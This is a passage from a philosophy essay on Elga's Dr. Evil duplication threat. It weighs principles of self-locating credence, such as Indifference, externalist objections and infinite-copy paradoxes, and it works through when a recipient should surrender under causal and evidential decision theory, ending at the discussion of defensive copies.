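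Frank Arntzenius devised an apparent counterexample, the Prisoner. A guard will turn off the light in a prisoner's cell at midnight if a fair coin lands heads, and leave it on if it lands tails. The prisoner has no clock. Late in the evening, with the light still on, he begins to think it may be past midnight, and he becomes more confident that the coin landed tails. The mere passage of time seems to have changed his credence about the coin. Bradley replies that the prisoner has learned something about the world, namely that the light is still on after he has felt a certain amount of time go by, which is more likely if the coin landed tails. *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization* (Bradley 2011) defends the same approach against both the Prisoner and Sleeping Beauty.

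Elga can't adopt this defence as it stands. Bradley accepts that his thesis implies Beauty's credence in heads should still be 1/2 when she wakes, whereas Elga thinks it should be 1/3. The thesis also may not cover Coma. Al went to sleep thinking there was a 90% chance that he would never wake up, so he seems to have been uncertain whether he would wake, and Bradley allows credences about the world to change in such cases.

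### What Dr. Evil may know that Dup does not

Elga assumes that what people should believe depends on how things seem to them from the inside. Externalists deny this, and Weatherson considers two versions of their view. According to the philosopher John Campbell, two people in duplicate prison cells looking at duplicate coffee cups have different experiences because they are seeing different cups. If so, Dr. Evil and Dup are not in similar predicaments. Indifference might still be true, but there would be no cases for it to apply to.

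Timothy Williamson's view of evidence poses a more direct objection to equal credence. He holds that a person's evidence is what they know, and nobody can know something false. Dr. Evil might know that he is on the moon, while Dup only seems to know it. If so, Dr. Evil has evidence that rules out his being Dup, and he may rationally be certain of who he is even though Dup feels just as certain.

Weatherson does not think this objection is devastating, since Elga presumably rejects both theories and assuming them would beg the question, but he does think it means fewer people will accept Indifference. Bradley replies that Elga claimed only that the two men are in subjectively indistinguishable states, not that they have the same evidence. He adds that a person working out what to believe has only his internal state to go on, but admits that this won't persuade an externalist.

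An externalist who rejects equal credence in Dr. Evil's case must also show that he still knows where he is after reading the letter. People can lose knowledge when they acquire a good reason for doubt, and a reliable report that someone in exactly your state is in a laboratory seems to be one. Looking around the battlestation won't restore the knowledge. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that photoreceptors respond to light in the same way wherever and whenever it reaches them, so someone who is unsure who he is can't find out by looking at the wall.

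Weatherson also describes someone who isn't sure whether externalism is true. This person doesn't know whether waking up with Al's memories is evidence that he is Al, and Weatherson takes this as another reason for him to have a range of credences.

### Copies that do not quite match

Weatherson's next case is about an epistemology student called Dakota. Dr. Evil has duplicated her 999 times and put the resulting thousand women in cells numbered 0 to 999. The walls are green in cell 0 and change gradually through blue at cell 250, red at 500 and yellow at 750, before returning to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart by colour. Dakota is in a bright green cell and wonders which number it is.

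Neighbouring cells are indistinguishable, so Indifference seems to require Dakota to give equal credence to being in cell 0 and to being in cell 1, then to cell 1 and cell 2, and so on all the way round. She would then have a credence of 1/1000 in being in each cell, including cell 500, which is red. This is absurd, because she can see that her walls are green. The problem arises because Indifference bases equal credence, which is transitive, on looking the same, which is not.

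Weatherson thinks Elga has two good replies. Elga could deny, as the philosopher Delia Graff Fara did, that different colours can be truly indistinguishable. Or he could redefine similarity so that two predicaments are similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments. Cells 3 and 4 look alike, but a person could tell some cell further along apart from one of them and not the other, so they would no longer count as similar.

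The redefinition saves the principle by narrowing it, so that it would not apply to a threatener whose copies were slightly imperfect. If the walls of Dup's replica were a very slightly different grey, for example, Indifference would not imply that the recipient should divide his credence equally. He might still have good reason to, since a difference he can't detect gives him no clue about who he is, but that reason would have to come from another principle.

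### Infinitely many copies

In another of Weatherson's stories, Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and written a serial number on each woman's leg in invisible ink, starting with 0 for the original. By Indifference, Morgan should have the same credence in each number being hers. That credence can't be above zero, because enough equal positive credences would add up to more than 1. So it must be 0, even though she is certain that one of the numbers is on her leg. This violates *countable additivity*, the axiom that the probability that one of an endless list of incompatible possibilities is true equals the sum of their individual probabilities. Morgan's credences add up to 0 when they should add up to 1.

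The problem gets worse when Dr. Evil reveals that he has made all the Morgans immortal, and that he erases their memories every fifty years and records the number of erasures on their right legs. Morgan wonders how likely it is that L, the number on her left leg, is at least as large as R, the number on her right leg. If L is 57, then 58 values of R (0 to 57) make this true and infinitely many make it false, so its probability is 0. The same holds for any other value of L. But if R is 68, then only 68 values of L make it false and infinitely many make it true, so its probability is 1. The same holds for any other value of R.

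Normally, if a claim would have the same probability whatever some number turned out to be, we can infer that it has that probability already. Morgan can't reason like this, because she would conclude that the same claim has probability 0 and probability 1. Weatherson finds this rule of inference more plausible than Indifference, but he doesn't claim to have refuted Elga. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had an independent reason for rejecting countable additivity, which was that he thought it should be possible to spread credence evenly over all the whole numbers.

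Weatherson's last story needs only the possibility of infinitely many copies. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on 6. Otherwise he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was when he entered the room, and tell them the same story. He will roll again and either torture both duplicates or make two duplicates of each, and so on until he tortures someone. He speeds up as he goes so that he can finish even an infinite series of rolls, and if he never rolls a 6, he will torture everyone.

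Odysseus can work out his chance of being tortured in two ways. Based on his own die, the chance is 1 in 6, since he is tortured if it lands on 6. He can also consider how many Odysseuses there will be in total. Dr. Evil tortures the only Odysseus if there is one, two if there are three, and four if there are seven. The proportion is always more than half, so by Indifference Odysseus's credence that he will be tortured should be above 1/2 whatever the total is. Further calculation shows that he should also have a credence of 0 in being the original. Even supposing that his serial number is below 8, that credence should be only 9/49.

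The conflict between the two calculations disappears if Dr. Evil has to stop rolling eventually. Suppose he rolls at most twice and lets everyone go if neither roll is a 6. In 36 typical runs, the results would be as follows.

| Result | Runs | Men in each run | Men tortured in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on the first roll | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 on the second roll | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| No 6 | 25 | 3 | 0 |

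There are 96 men altogether, and Dr. Evil tortures 16 of them, exactly one in six. He no longer tortures more than half of the men in every run, because in most runs he tortures nobody. Without a last roll, there is no group of lucky men to bring the average down. So neither Morgan nor Odysseus gives a reason to doubt that someone who knows there are N copies, for some finite N, should divide his credence equally.

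We may not be entitled to assume that the number of duplicates is finite. Nick Bostrom points out that, on current physical theories, an infinite universe would almost certainly contain every possible human brain state, and he thinks the universe quite likely is infinite. Dr. Evil's state would then occur infinitely many times even if the PDF made no duplicates, and the recipient could not use the formula N/(N+1) to set a credence. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, consider only finite cases and admit that this is an extreme idealization. The problem affects Elga and anyone else who wants to compare groups of observers in an infinite universe.

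### Beliefs from before the letter

Schwarz is not convinced that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. In a 2004 blog post called *Indifference*, he objects instead that the principle is arbitrary and still leads to scepticism. Elga applies it only to predicaments in the same possible world, and Schwarz sees no more reason for this than for applying it only to predicaments in the same city. The principle leads to scepticism, he argues, because anyone with enough skill and money could build a brain in a vat with experiences just like yours, and you would then have to take seriously the possibility that you were that brain. He adds that you can't be very sure no such brain exists anywhere in space and time, so by Elga's principle you shouldn't be very sure that you have hands.

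But Indifference only divides the credence you already give to the claim that such a brain exists. If that credence is 1%, your credence that you are the brain should be only about 0.5%. Schwarz's argument is strong only for someone who thinks duplicates are fairly likely.

Schwarz suggests instead that two possibilities deserve equal credence if they fit equally well with both your present evidence and your earlier beliefs. Before the letter came, Dr. Evil believed that he was on the moon. Only being Dr. Evil, not Dup, fits that belief, so Schwarz concludes that Dr. Evil "should be unimpressed". This principle would also explain how someone could agree with Elga about O'Leary but not about Dr. Evil. O'Leary expected to wake at both 1:00 and 2:00, so his earlier beliefs don't favour either time.

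This principle's weakness is that it protects any earlier belief, good or bad. Schwarz accepts that someone who started out certain of creationism could remain certain of it. In Coma, the principle would also permit the relieved "I made it!" that Elga thinks is plainly wrong.

Dogramaci and colleagues look for a less dogmatic way to avoid scepticism. They consider a bias against being deceived, on which you should give more credence to being an undeceived person than to being a deceived one in the same world. With a discount factor of 0.1, the deceived person gets a tenth of the undeceived one's credence. The recipient of the letter would then have a credence of 10/11 that he is Dr. Evil and 1/11 that he is Dup.

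The argument for the bias starts from why we are entitled to assume we aren't deceived. One common answer is that nobody could inquire into anything without trusting himself. This gives you a reason to trust yourself but not to think that other people are undeceived, since you can still inquire while believing that they are deluded. The bias would let you accept that there are many deluded copies of you and still think that you are probably not one of them.

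But the bias has odd effects on beliefs about chance. Dogramaci and colleagues describe a world with one person on Monday, who is in a green room. She dies, and then someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the only person on Tuesday is in a white room lit to look green, so she is deceived. If it lands tails, the only person on Tuesday is in a room that really is green. Suppose you might be any of these people, and the discount factor is 0.1. If you give heads and tails equal credence overall, then conditional on its being Monday, your credence that the untossed fair coin will land heads must be 20/31. If you instead give them equal credence conditional on its being Monday, you must give heads less credence than tails overall, even though the coin is fair.

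One way to avoid both results is to include the possibility that you never existed. You then treat your own existence as evidence for worlds with more people, and especially more undeceived people. This is a controversial assumption to accept in order to keep the bias.

It is also hard to say who counts as deceived. Someone who presses a button marked "red light" in a room that she knows is white will see a red wall, as she expected, and she isn't deceived in any sense that matters. Dogramaci and colleagues therefore consider counting people as deceived when the credences that are rational for them are inaccurate. They reject this as circular, because the bias is supposed to help determine which credences are rational. Dr. Evil's case shows the circularity, since each of two assumptions about what is rational supports itself. If it is rational for both readers to be 50% confident of being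 Dr. Evil, then they are equally inaccurate, neither is more deceived than the other, and the bias does not apply. If it is rational for both to be 90% confident, then Dup is badly mistaken, and the bias supports the 90%.

### Whether anything determines which copy one is

Adlam's view that no rule of reason fixes the recipient's credence counts against Weatherson's range as well as Elga's equal split. She contrasts the recipient's situation with ordinary doubts about one's place in the world. If you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is, a biological process determined when you woke, so you can base your credences on how long people usually sleep. No such process determined whether the recipient is Dr. Evil or Dup. There are physical facts about Dr. Evil and about Dup, but no further event "dropped" somebody into one of the two, so there is nothing for the recipient's credence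 to match.

Adlam argues that if you judge credences by whether the bets they recommend pay off, the right credences depend on whose winnings you care about. Suppose experimenters make five copies of you, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed them so that each copy's body mass is proportional to her number. Each copy then bets on her own number before she can find out how heavy she is. If the copies want as many of them to win as possible, they should all bet on 1, since two of them will win. But if they care about each winner in proportion to her mass, they should all bet on 10, because the heaviest copy counts for 10/18 and the two lightest together for only 2/18. They will then bet as if each had a credence of 10/18 that she was the heaviest. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, credences of this kind only express how much someone cares about each copy, and that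 rationality does not determine whom people should care about.

This doesn't seem to fit Dr. Evil, who cares only about himself and wants to know whether the PDF is about to torture *him*, not how much Dup's suffering matters. Adlam replies that selfish copies in the same state will all choose the same way, so none of them can find a strategy that benefits himself more than the others. That is true, but it only shows that Dr. Evil can't act on his selfishness separately from the others. His question may still have a sensible answer.

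Adlam also argues that frequencies can't determine how confident the recipient should be that he is the original. Unlike a gambler, who can roll a die many times and count his wins, the recipient can't repeat the duplication and count how often he turns out to be the original. This is because if anyone could follow "the same" man through several duplications, his history would identify him and his uncertainty would be about what had happened in the world.

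Adlam has shown that no physical process fixes the recipient's credence, but a principle of reason might. A defender of Indifference can therefore accept Adlam's result and still deny that the recipient may believe whatever he likes. Jones and Müller likewise argue that physical theories can't always determine what people who are going to be duplicated should expect. They take this as a reason to look for another way to make reliable predictions, not as proof that none exists.

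In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam argues that the principle of equal shares is ambiguous until someone specifies what gets a share. If you divide the possible results of a die throw into the six faces, the chance of a 1 is 1/6, but if you divide them into "one" and "not one", it is 1/2. We use the six faces because the throw is symmetric, but with copies there is no throw to justify a particular division. Some physicists who believe that the universe constantly branches into many versions also weight the versions of a person by a quantity from quantum theory instead of giving each an equal share.

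For a single perfect copy, this ambiguity makes little difference. Dr. Evil and Dup have the same mass and the same thoughts, so most natural ways of dividing the credence would give each of them one half. The ambiguity matters more if the PDF creates nine copies. Counting each man separately gives the recipient a credence of 0.9 that he is a copy, but dividing the possibilities into "original" and "copy" gives 0.5, however many copies there are. Counting each man seems more natural, since each copy is a complete person who could be reading the letter, but it assumes that the nine copies are nine separate possibilities for who the reader is.

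### One experience or two

Bostrom asks a question that bears on this assumption. If two brains are in exactly the same state, are there two experiences that feel the same, or one experience that both brains produce? He argues that there are two, and calls the view that there is only one *Unification*. He keeps this separate from the question of whether there would be one person or two.

One of Bostrom's arguments against Unification is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain that was in severe pain would not add any pain to the world. Torturing someone would cause no extra pain if a brain in the same state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe that contains every possible brain state, nobody could cause any pain. He thinks we should reject a view with these consequences.

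He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. Suppose the background radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, a few observers will mistakenly measure it as 3.1 kelvin, but far more will correctly measure 2.7, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence that the temperature is 2.7. According to Unification, each exact type of experience exists only once, however many brains have it. There would then be about as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, and a reading would be very weak evidence of the true temperature.

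The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification with a story about two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap small matching parts until all the matter has changed ends. If you are one of these brains, you end up on the other side without crossing the table at any particular moment, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, and that it does not matter whether we say the brains have changed places or exchanged their matter.

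If Bostrom is right, nine copies add nine experiences to Dr. Evil's, and someone who divides his credence equally among experiences will agree with Elga that he is 90% likely to be a copy. If Unification is right, there is only one experience of reading the letter, occurring in ten places, so the reader does not have ten experiences to divide his credence among. He could still ask what he will experience next. If the PDF tortured all nine copies in exactly the same way, there would be one experience of torture and one of being safe on the moon, so counting experiences would give him no more reason to fear torture with nine copies than with one. Elga's principle is about individuals rather than experiences, so it would still make him 90% likely to be a copy, but it would be harder to see why the extra individuals should matter to a selfish man.

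Even on Bostrom's view, the number of copies can be unclear. He assumes that a suitable computer program could have experiences, and imagines slicing every wire of a computer running such a program lengthwise to make two computers. He argues that a second experience begins when insulation is inserted between the halves, since only then could each half keep computing if the other received different signals. On his view, moving the halves apart afterwards makes no difference. If the insulation covers only part of the circuit, or lasts only part of the time, Bostrom thinks that part of the experience may occur twice, and that in some cases the number of experiences need not be a whole number. Elga's principle gives each copy an equal share of credence, but it does not determine how large a share a partial copy should get.

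## From credence to action

Whether the recipient should surrender depends on how likely he thinks it is that he is a copy and on what he stands to lose. Suppose for now that the copies exist, that the threatener will certainly torture any copy who refuses, and that the recipient cares only about his own fate, as Elga's Dr. Evil does.

### The surrender threshold

Let q be the recipient's credence that he is a threatened copy, and 1 − q his credence that he is the original. If he is a copy, he loses t by refusing, where t is the difference in value between torture and the good treatment that the PDF promises. If he is the original, he loses c by surrendering, where c covers his plans, his freedom and whatever the PDF does to him afterwards. Both t and c are measured on the same scale, in arbitrary units.

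| | He is a copy (credence q) | He is the original (credence 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| He surrenders | 0 | −c |
| He refuses | −t | 0 |

Both outcomes are scored zero, even though a well-treated prisoner in a laboratory is presumably worse off than a free man on the moon. The recipient can't choose which man to be, so only the difference his act makes in each column matters.

Refusing has an expected loss of qt, and surrendering has an expected loss of (1 − q)c. He should therefore surrender if qt is greater than (1 − q)c, or equivalently, if q is greater than c/(c + t).

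If he accepts Indifference and there are N copies, q is N/(N + 1) and 1 − q is 1/(N + 1). The common denominator cancels, so he should surrender if Nt is greater than c.

Suppose t is 100. If c is 40, one copy makes surrender the better choice, because 100 is greater than 40. If c is 150, it takes two copies, because 200 is greater than 150 but 100 is not. A fanatic for whom c is 5,000 would hold out against 50 copies and surrender to 51. Under Indifference, then, a threatener can overcome any finite attachment to the plan by making enough copies.

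With one copy, the rule is just t > c. Elga assumes this when he concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, and so do Azhar, Guth and Namjoo in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*.

### How much the exact credence matters

At t = 100 and c = 40, the threshold c/(c + t) is about 0.29, so the recipient doesn't need a credence of exactly one half to have reason to surrender. Even a man who is 70% sure that he is the original should give in, since his expected loss is 30 if he refuses and 28 if he surrenders. So for moderate values of c, Elga's conclusion about what to do can hold even if his argument for an equal split fails.

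The case for surrendering does not hold for every uneven split of credence. Critics of Elga's derivation leave the recipient free to be 99% sure that he is the original. His expected loss is then 1 if he refuses and 39.6 if he surrenders, so he may refuse. The threatener could still move him with a worse threat, but t would have to be more than 3,960, or more than 360 if he were 90% sure.

Whether making more copies could sway such a man depends on why he is so confident. Suppose he has the bias against being deceived that Dogramaci and colleagues consider, with a discount factor of 0.1. Each copy then counts for a tenth as much as the original, and he should surrender if Nt/10 is greater than c. At c = 40, the threatener needs five copies instead of one, but the threat can still work. If rationality doesn't dictate how he divides his credence, as Adlam holds, he can stay 99% sure of who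 he is however many copies there are.

### Acting on a range of credences

Weatherson would let the recipient have a range of credences instead of a single number. If his credence that he is a copy ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, surrendering is still the better choice at c = 40, because the whole range lies above the threshold of 0.29. His expected loss is between 40 and 60 if he refuses and between 16 and 24 if he surrenders.

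A range of 0.2 to 0.8 is harder to act on because it includes the threshold. At 0.2, Dr. Evil's expected loss is 20 if he refuses and 32 if he surrenders, so he should refuse. At 0.8, it is 80 if he refuses and 8 if he surrenders, so he should surrender. Weatherson welcomes this sort of result because he thinks that ignorance about one's identity should offer "little or no guidance" in decisions that depend on it. But Dr. Evil has only ten minutes to act, so he needs a further rule.

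The most tolerant rule permits any act that is best according to at least one credence in the range. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, attributes a rule of this kind to Isaac Levi, who adds conditions that depend on the agent's values. If those conditions rule nothing out, Dr. Evil may either surrender or refuse.

In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich (2021) defends a similar principle for people whose values are also imprecise. Dr. Evil's values may well be imprecise, since it is hard to say exactly how being tortured compares with failing to destroy the Earth. Suppose his c could be anything from 30 to 120. With one copy and t = 100, he should surrender if c is below 100 and refuse if it is above. Weirich's principle permits either choice, even if he accepts Indifference and is exactly 50% confident that he is a copy.

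A more cautious rule, which Elga takes from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, is to choose the act with "the largest minimal expected utility". Under this rule, Dr. Evil should choose the act whose worst expected result over the whole range is less bad. With a range of 0.2 to 0.8, the worst expected loss is 80 if he refuses and 32 if he surrenders, so he should surrender.

When there is only one copy, the cautious rule always agrees with Indifference, provided the recipient treats his two possible identities alike. If his credence in each ranges up to 0.8, the worst expected loss is 0.8t for refusing and 0.8c for surrendering. He should therefore surrender if t is greater than c, whatever the upper limit. So a cautious follower of Weatherson would reject Elga's principle and still do what Elga recommends.

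Indifference and the cautious rule can give different advice when there are more copies. Suppose there are nine, c is 150, and the recipient is so uncertain that his credence in each of his ten possible identities ranges from 0 to 1. His worst expected loss is 100 if he refuses and 150 if he surrenders, so the cautious rule favours refusing, and would still do so with nine thousand copies. Under Indifference, two copies are enough to favour surrendering. Extreme uncertainty about who he is therefore does not protect him from a threat with one copy, but it stops the threatener from gaining anything by making more.

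Elga objects to both rules because they can lead someone to turn down a certain profit. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, then immediately offers you another that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know about both offers in advance. Taking both bets guarantees you $5, so it seems irrational to refuse both. Yet the tolerant rule lets you refuse each bet, and the cautious rule tells you to refuse each if you consider them separately, since their worst expected results are losses of $5 and $7.50.

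Elga also considers acting on the midpoint of the range, which here is 45%. This would prevent you from refusing both bets. Under this rule, Dr. Evil would surrender at c = 40, since the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5. But Elga thinks the rule defeats the purpose of having a range. If your evidence is too thin to support an exact credence, it is strange for it to support exact betting odds.

Elga concluded that rational people always have exact credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists several replies. Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one kind of rule for imprecise credences does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a rule can be legitimate even if it permits refusing both.

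There is still no agreed rule for acting on a range of credences. Weatherson, in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, finds the earlier proposals incoherent and offers a more modest one. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) treats a range of credences as a kind of vagueness, so that an act is clearly permissible if it is permissible on every credence in the range. On this approach, a recipient whose credences range from 0.2 to 0.8 would have no definite answer about whether he may refuse.

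Elga's bets are a problem for people who make a series of choices. Dr. Evil makes only one, so the bets give him little reason to distrust the cautious rule. That rule tells him to surrender to a threat that involves one copy whenever torture would be worse for him than giving up the plan.

### Wanting the plan to succeed whoever one is

So far we have assumed that a recipient who is a copy loses nothing by surrendering, because his controls are fake and he doesn't care what happens on the moon. But a man who has devoted his life to destroying the Earth may want it destroyed even if he isn't the one who does it.

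Armstrong (2011) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that exact copies can have different preferences. Two nationalists might both believe "my country right or wrong" and want opposite things because they live in different countries. Selfish copies differ in the same way, since each wants good things for itself. Copies devoted to a cause all want the same thing, because they share the cause.

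Suppose a recipient has both kinds of preference. He wants the plan to succeed whoever he is, and he fears being tortured himself but doesn't mind if the PDF tortures anyone else. Let c now be the loss he assigns to the plan's failure, which happens if the original surrenders. Suppose also that the original and all the copies will choose alike, because they are in the same state and have the same information.

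What he should do depends on a long-standing dispute about rational choice. According to *causal decision theory*, he should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. According to *evidential decision theory*, he should choose the act he would be most pleased to learn he had chosen. As MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues explain in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, a causal theorist multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability that the act causes it, while an evidential theorist multiplies it by the probability of the outcome given the act.

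The threshold of c/(c + t) holds under both theories if the recipient is purely selfish. This is because his fate depends only on his own action, and surrendering gives him no evidence about whether he is the original or a copy, since they all do the same.

They can disagree about the recipient who wants the plan to succeed. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes how a causal theorist who doesn't know which position he occupies can work out the effects of an act in each position and weight them by his credence that he is there. If the recipient is a copy, surrendering saves him from a loss of t and has no effect on the plan. If he is the original, he loses c by surrendering. What the others do affects his outcome equally whether or not he surrenders, so it doesn't change the comparison. He should surrender if Nt is greater than c, just as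 before.

An evidential theorist reasons that if he surrenders, the original surrenders too, so the plan certainly fails and he loses c. If he refuses, the original also refuses and the plan succeeds, but he has an N/(N + 1) chance of being one of the men the PDF tortures. He should therefore surrender only if tN/(N + 1) is greater than c.

With nine copies, t = 100 and c = 150, the causal theorist expects to lose 90 by refusing and 15 by surrendering, and so surrenders. The evidential theorist also expects to lose 90 by refusing, but 150 by surrendering, and so refuses. The table shows how many copies the threatener would need at different values of c, with t held at 100.

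| Loss if the plan fails (c) | Copies needed against a causal theorist | Copies needed against an evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 |
| 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 150 | 2 | No number is enough |

The last row follows because N/(N + 1) is always less than 1. Making more copies brings the evidential theorist closer to certainty that he faces torture. But if he would accept certain torture to save the plan, he has no reason to give in when torture is less than certain.

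### Exact twins

The disagreement is easier to see in a simpler case. Two exact duplicates sit in separate, identical rooms. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for himself, and each cares only about his own money. A causal theorist takes the thousand, because his choice doesn't affect what the other man sends, so taking it leaves him a thousand dollars richer whatever the other man does. His twin reasons the same way, so each gets a thousand. If both had been evidential theorists, each would have sent the money and received a million.

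Critics object that causal decision theory has each man compare outcomes that can't occur. If the two must make the same choice, neither will take the thousand while the other sends the million.

The threat with nine copies has the same structure. If the causal theorist expects everyone else to refuse, he calculates an expected loss of 15 from surrendering and 90 from refusing. If he expects everyone else to surrender, the figures are 150 and 225. Surrendering is better by 75 either way. But all ten men choose alike, so either they all refuse, with an expected loss of 90, or they all surrender, with a loss of 150. The figures of 15 and 225 describe a recipient who acts differently from everyone else, which is impossible here.

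A causal theorist can reply that a copy who refuses goes to the torture chamber for nothing, because his refusal does not protect the battlestation. A formal result also supports the causal theorist. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) considers *additive* games, in which the total payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each time someone chooses. In these games, a causal theorist who shares Elga's view of the Sleeping Beauty problem always maximises the total payoff expected at the start.

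If all ten men refuse, nine of them suffer a loss of 100 each, for a total of 900. If they all surrender, the total is 150, counting the loss of the plan once. Surrendering is therefore better for the group, but that doesn't show that it serves this recipient's goals, because he isn't trying to minimise the total. He counts the plan in full and counts torture only if it happens to him.

Some people hope that uncertainty about who one is can save causal theory from results like this, and their example is *Newcomb's problem*. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. A causal theorist ordinarily takes both, because the contents are already settled. But if the predictor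 works by simulating you, you might be the simulation, and then taking only the closed box would cause her to put the million in it.

This works only if the simulated person cares how much money the real one gets. A selfish simulated person who expects the predictor to switch him off has no reason to help. It doesn't work for the twins, because whichever twin you are, taking the thousand leaves you a thousand dollars better off than sending the million would. Even if one twin wore a red hat and the other a blue one, so that each knew who he was, they could still be very likely to choose alike, and the objection to causal theory would remain.

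The threat is another case in which this uncertainty doesn't help. The causal theorist already gives a credence of 0.9 to being a copy, so surrendering seems to him unlikely to do much harm. He reasons that he is probably not the original, whose surrender would ruin the plan, but he ignores the fact that the original will do whatever he does. If he were certain that he was the original, he would refuse to surrender, and so would an evidential theorist with the same goals.

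For exact copies who are bound to choose alike, the evidential comparison seems better, because it uses only results that can occur. The case for it weakens if their choices are less closely linked. With nine copies and c = 150, if a copy's surrendering makes the original's surrender more likely by less than about 56 percentage points, an evidential theorist should surrender as well.

Evidential decision theory also has problems when agents are duplicated. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) describes a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which an evidential theorist accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. His argument requires her to treat her choice as evidence of what she would do when she had different but "symmetric" information. The recipients of the PDF's letter all have the same information, so the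 argument doesn't apply to them directly. It would be more relevant if their information differed symmetrically, for example if the threatener painted each copy's room a different colour.

### Being unsure which theory is right

A recipient may not know which of these theories to follow. MacAskill and colleagues argue that he should then hedge, giving a theory more weight if he is more confident in it or if it implies that more is at stake. With nine copies, surrendering is better by 75 units of value according to causal theory, and refusing is better by 60 according to evidential theory. He should therefore surrender if he is equally confident in both, and refuse only if he is more than about 56% confident in evidential theory. This assumes that a unit of value is worth the same on both theories, and MacAskill and colleagues accept that such comparisons need a defence.

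They also argue that an altruist should usually end up following evidential theory, because the universe probably contains many people whose choices resemble hers. Under evidential theory, her choice to do good is evidence that all of them will do good too, so more is at stake than under causal theory, where their choices don't count because she has no effect on them.

Unlike an altruist, this recipient has more reason to surrender when there are more copies. With 99 copies, surrendering is better by 97.5 according to causal theory, while refusing is better by only 51 according to evidential theory. He should now refuse only if he is at least about 66% confident in evidential theory.

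### Fear for oneself and concern for the copies

Dr. Evil says he doesn't care what happens to any duplicates, but other recipients might. Armstrong notes that such concern can't be taken for granted even between one person's successive selves. It isn't obvious that Sleeping Beauty would give up a chocolate on Monday so that the self who wakes on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday, could have three.

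Suppose the recipient minds the torture of any copy as much as his own, and knows that everyone will choose alike. If they all refuse, the loss is Nt, and if they all surrender, it is c. On evidential decision theory, he should surrender if Nt is greater than c. His credence about who he is plays no part in the calculation, so disputes about whether it should be one half, a range or anything he likes don't affect his choice. Armstrong bases a decision theory on this kind of reasoning, in which agents work out what to do from how their choices are linked and how much they care about one another, without first assigning a probability to being each person.

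Concern for copies can therefore give someone a reason to surrender even if he is certain that he is the original. He has no fear for himself, so q is 0. Suppose there are nine copies, c is 40, and he cares about the torture of each copy a twentieth as much as he would about his own. If he refuses, he should expect all nine copies to refuse as well. He counts their torture as a loss of 9 × 5, or 45, which is more than the 40 he would lose by surrendering.

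This reason to surrender depends on the original treating his own choice as evidence of what the copies will choose. In Elga's story the PDF tortures a copy for what that copy does, so the original can't rescue anyone by surrendering. If he is a causal theorist and certain that he is the original, he has no reason to surrender, however much he cares about the copies. If the PDF had instead threatened to torture the copies unless the original surrendered, the threat would work on a causal theorist too. That would be ordinary hostage-taking, and the hostages would not have to be copies.

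The source of the defiant Dr. Evil's certainty about who he is also matters. Every copy shares his grounds for it, so the copies are just as certain as he is and will probably act as he does. If he had real proof that he was on the moon, he would know something none of the copies knew, and his choice would be much weaker evidence of theirs.

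## Making copies of oneself as a defence

Near the end of his paper, Elga points out that Dr. Evil, like the threatener, could make copies of himself. Suppose that before any letter arrives, he installs hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state that matches his own, and he will torture any brain that surrenders. When the letter comes, whoever reads it should be confident that he is one of these brains. If he is, surrendering will get him tortured, so he ought to refuse.

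### The new threshold

Suppose the PDF has made N copies, Dr. Evil has made M defensive copies, and everyone reads the letter in the same state. Let d be the loss a defensive copy suffers if Dr. Evil punishes it.

| | Threatened copy | Original | Defensive copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | N | 1 | M |
| Loss if he refuses | t | 0 | 0 |
| Loss if he surrenders | 0 | c | d |

Under Indifference, the recipient has a credence of 1/(1 + N + M) in being each of these readers. His expected loss is Nt/(1 + N + M) if he refuses and (c + Md)/(1 + N + M) if he surrenders. The denominators cancel, so a selfish recipient should surrender only if Nt is greater than c + Md. Without defensive copies, this is the earlier rule that Nt must be greater than c.

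The defence depends on Dr. Evil planning to punish the copies he makes. Suppose he installs 300 brains but has no plans to hurt them, and the PDF makes one copy. The recipient's credence that he is Dup falls from 1/2 to 1/302, and so does his credence that he is the original. With t = 100 and c = 40, he still expects to lose two and a half times as much by refusing as by surrendering.

Harmless brains can help a different sort of recipient, an evidential theorist who wants the plan to succeed whoever he is. With one threatened copy, he expects to lose 50 by refusing and 40 by surrendering, so he surrenders. Adding one harmless brain lowers his chance of being Dup to a third, and his expected loss from refusing to about 33. He would still lose 40 by surrendering, because that means the plan fails, so he should refuse. The PDF can get him to surrender again by making a second threatened copy,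 which raises his expected loss from refusing back to 50.

### Several rounds of the race

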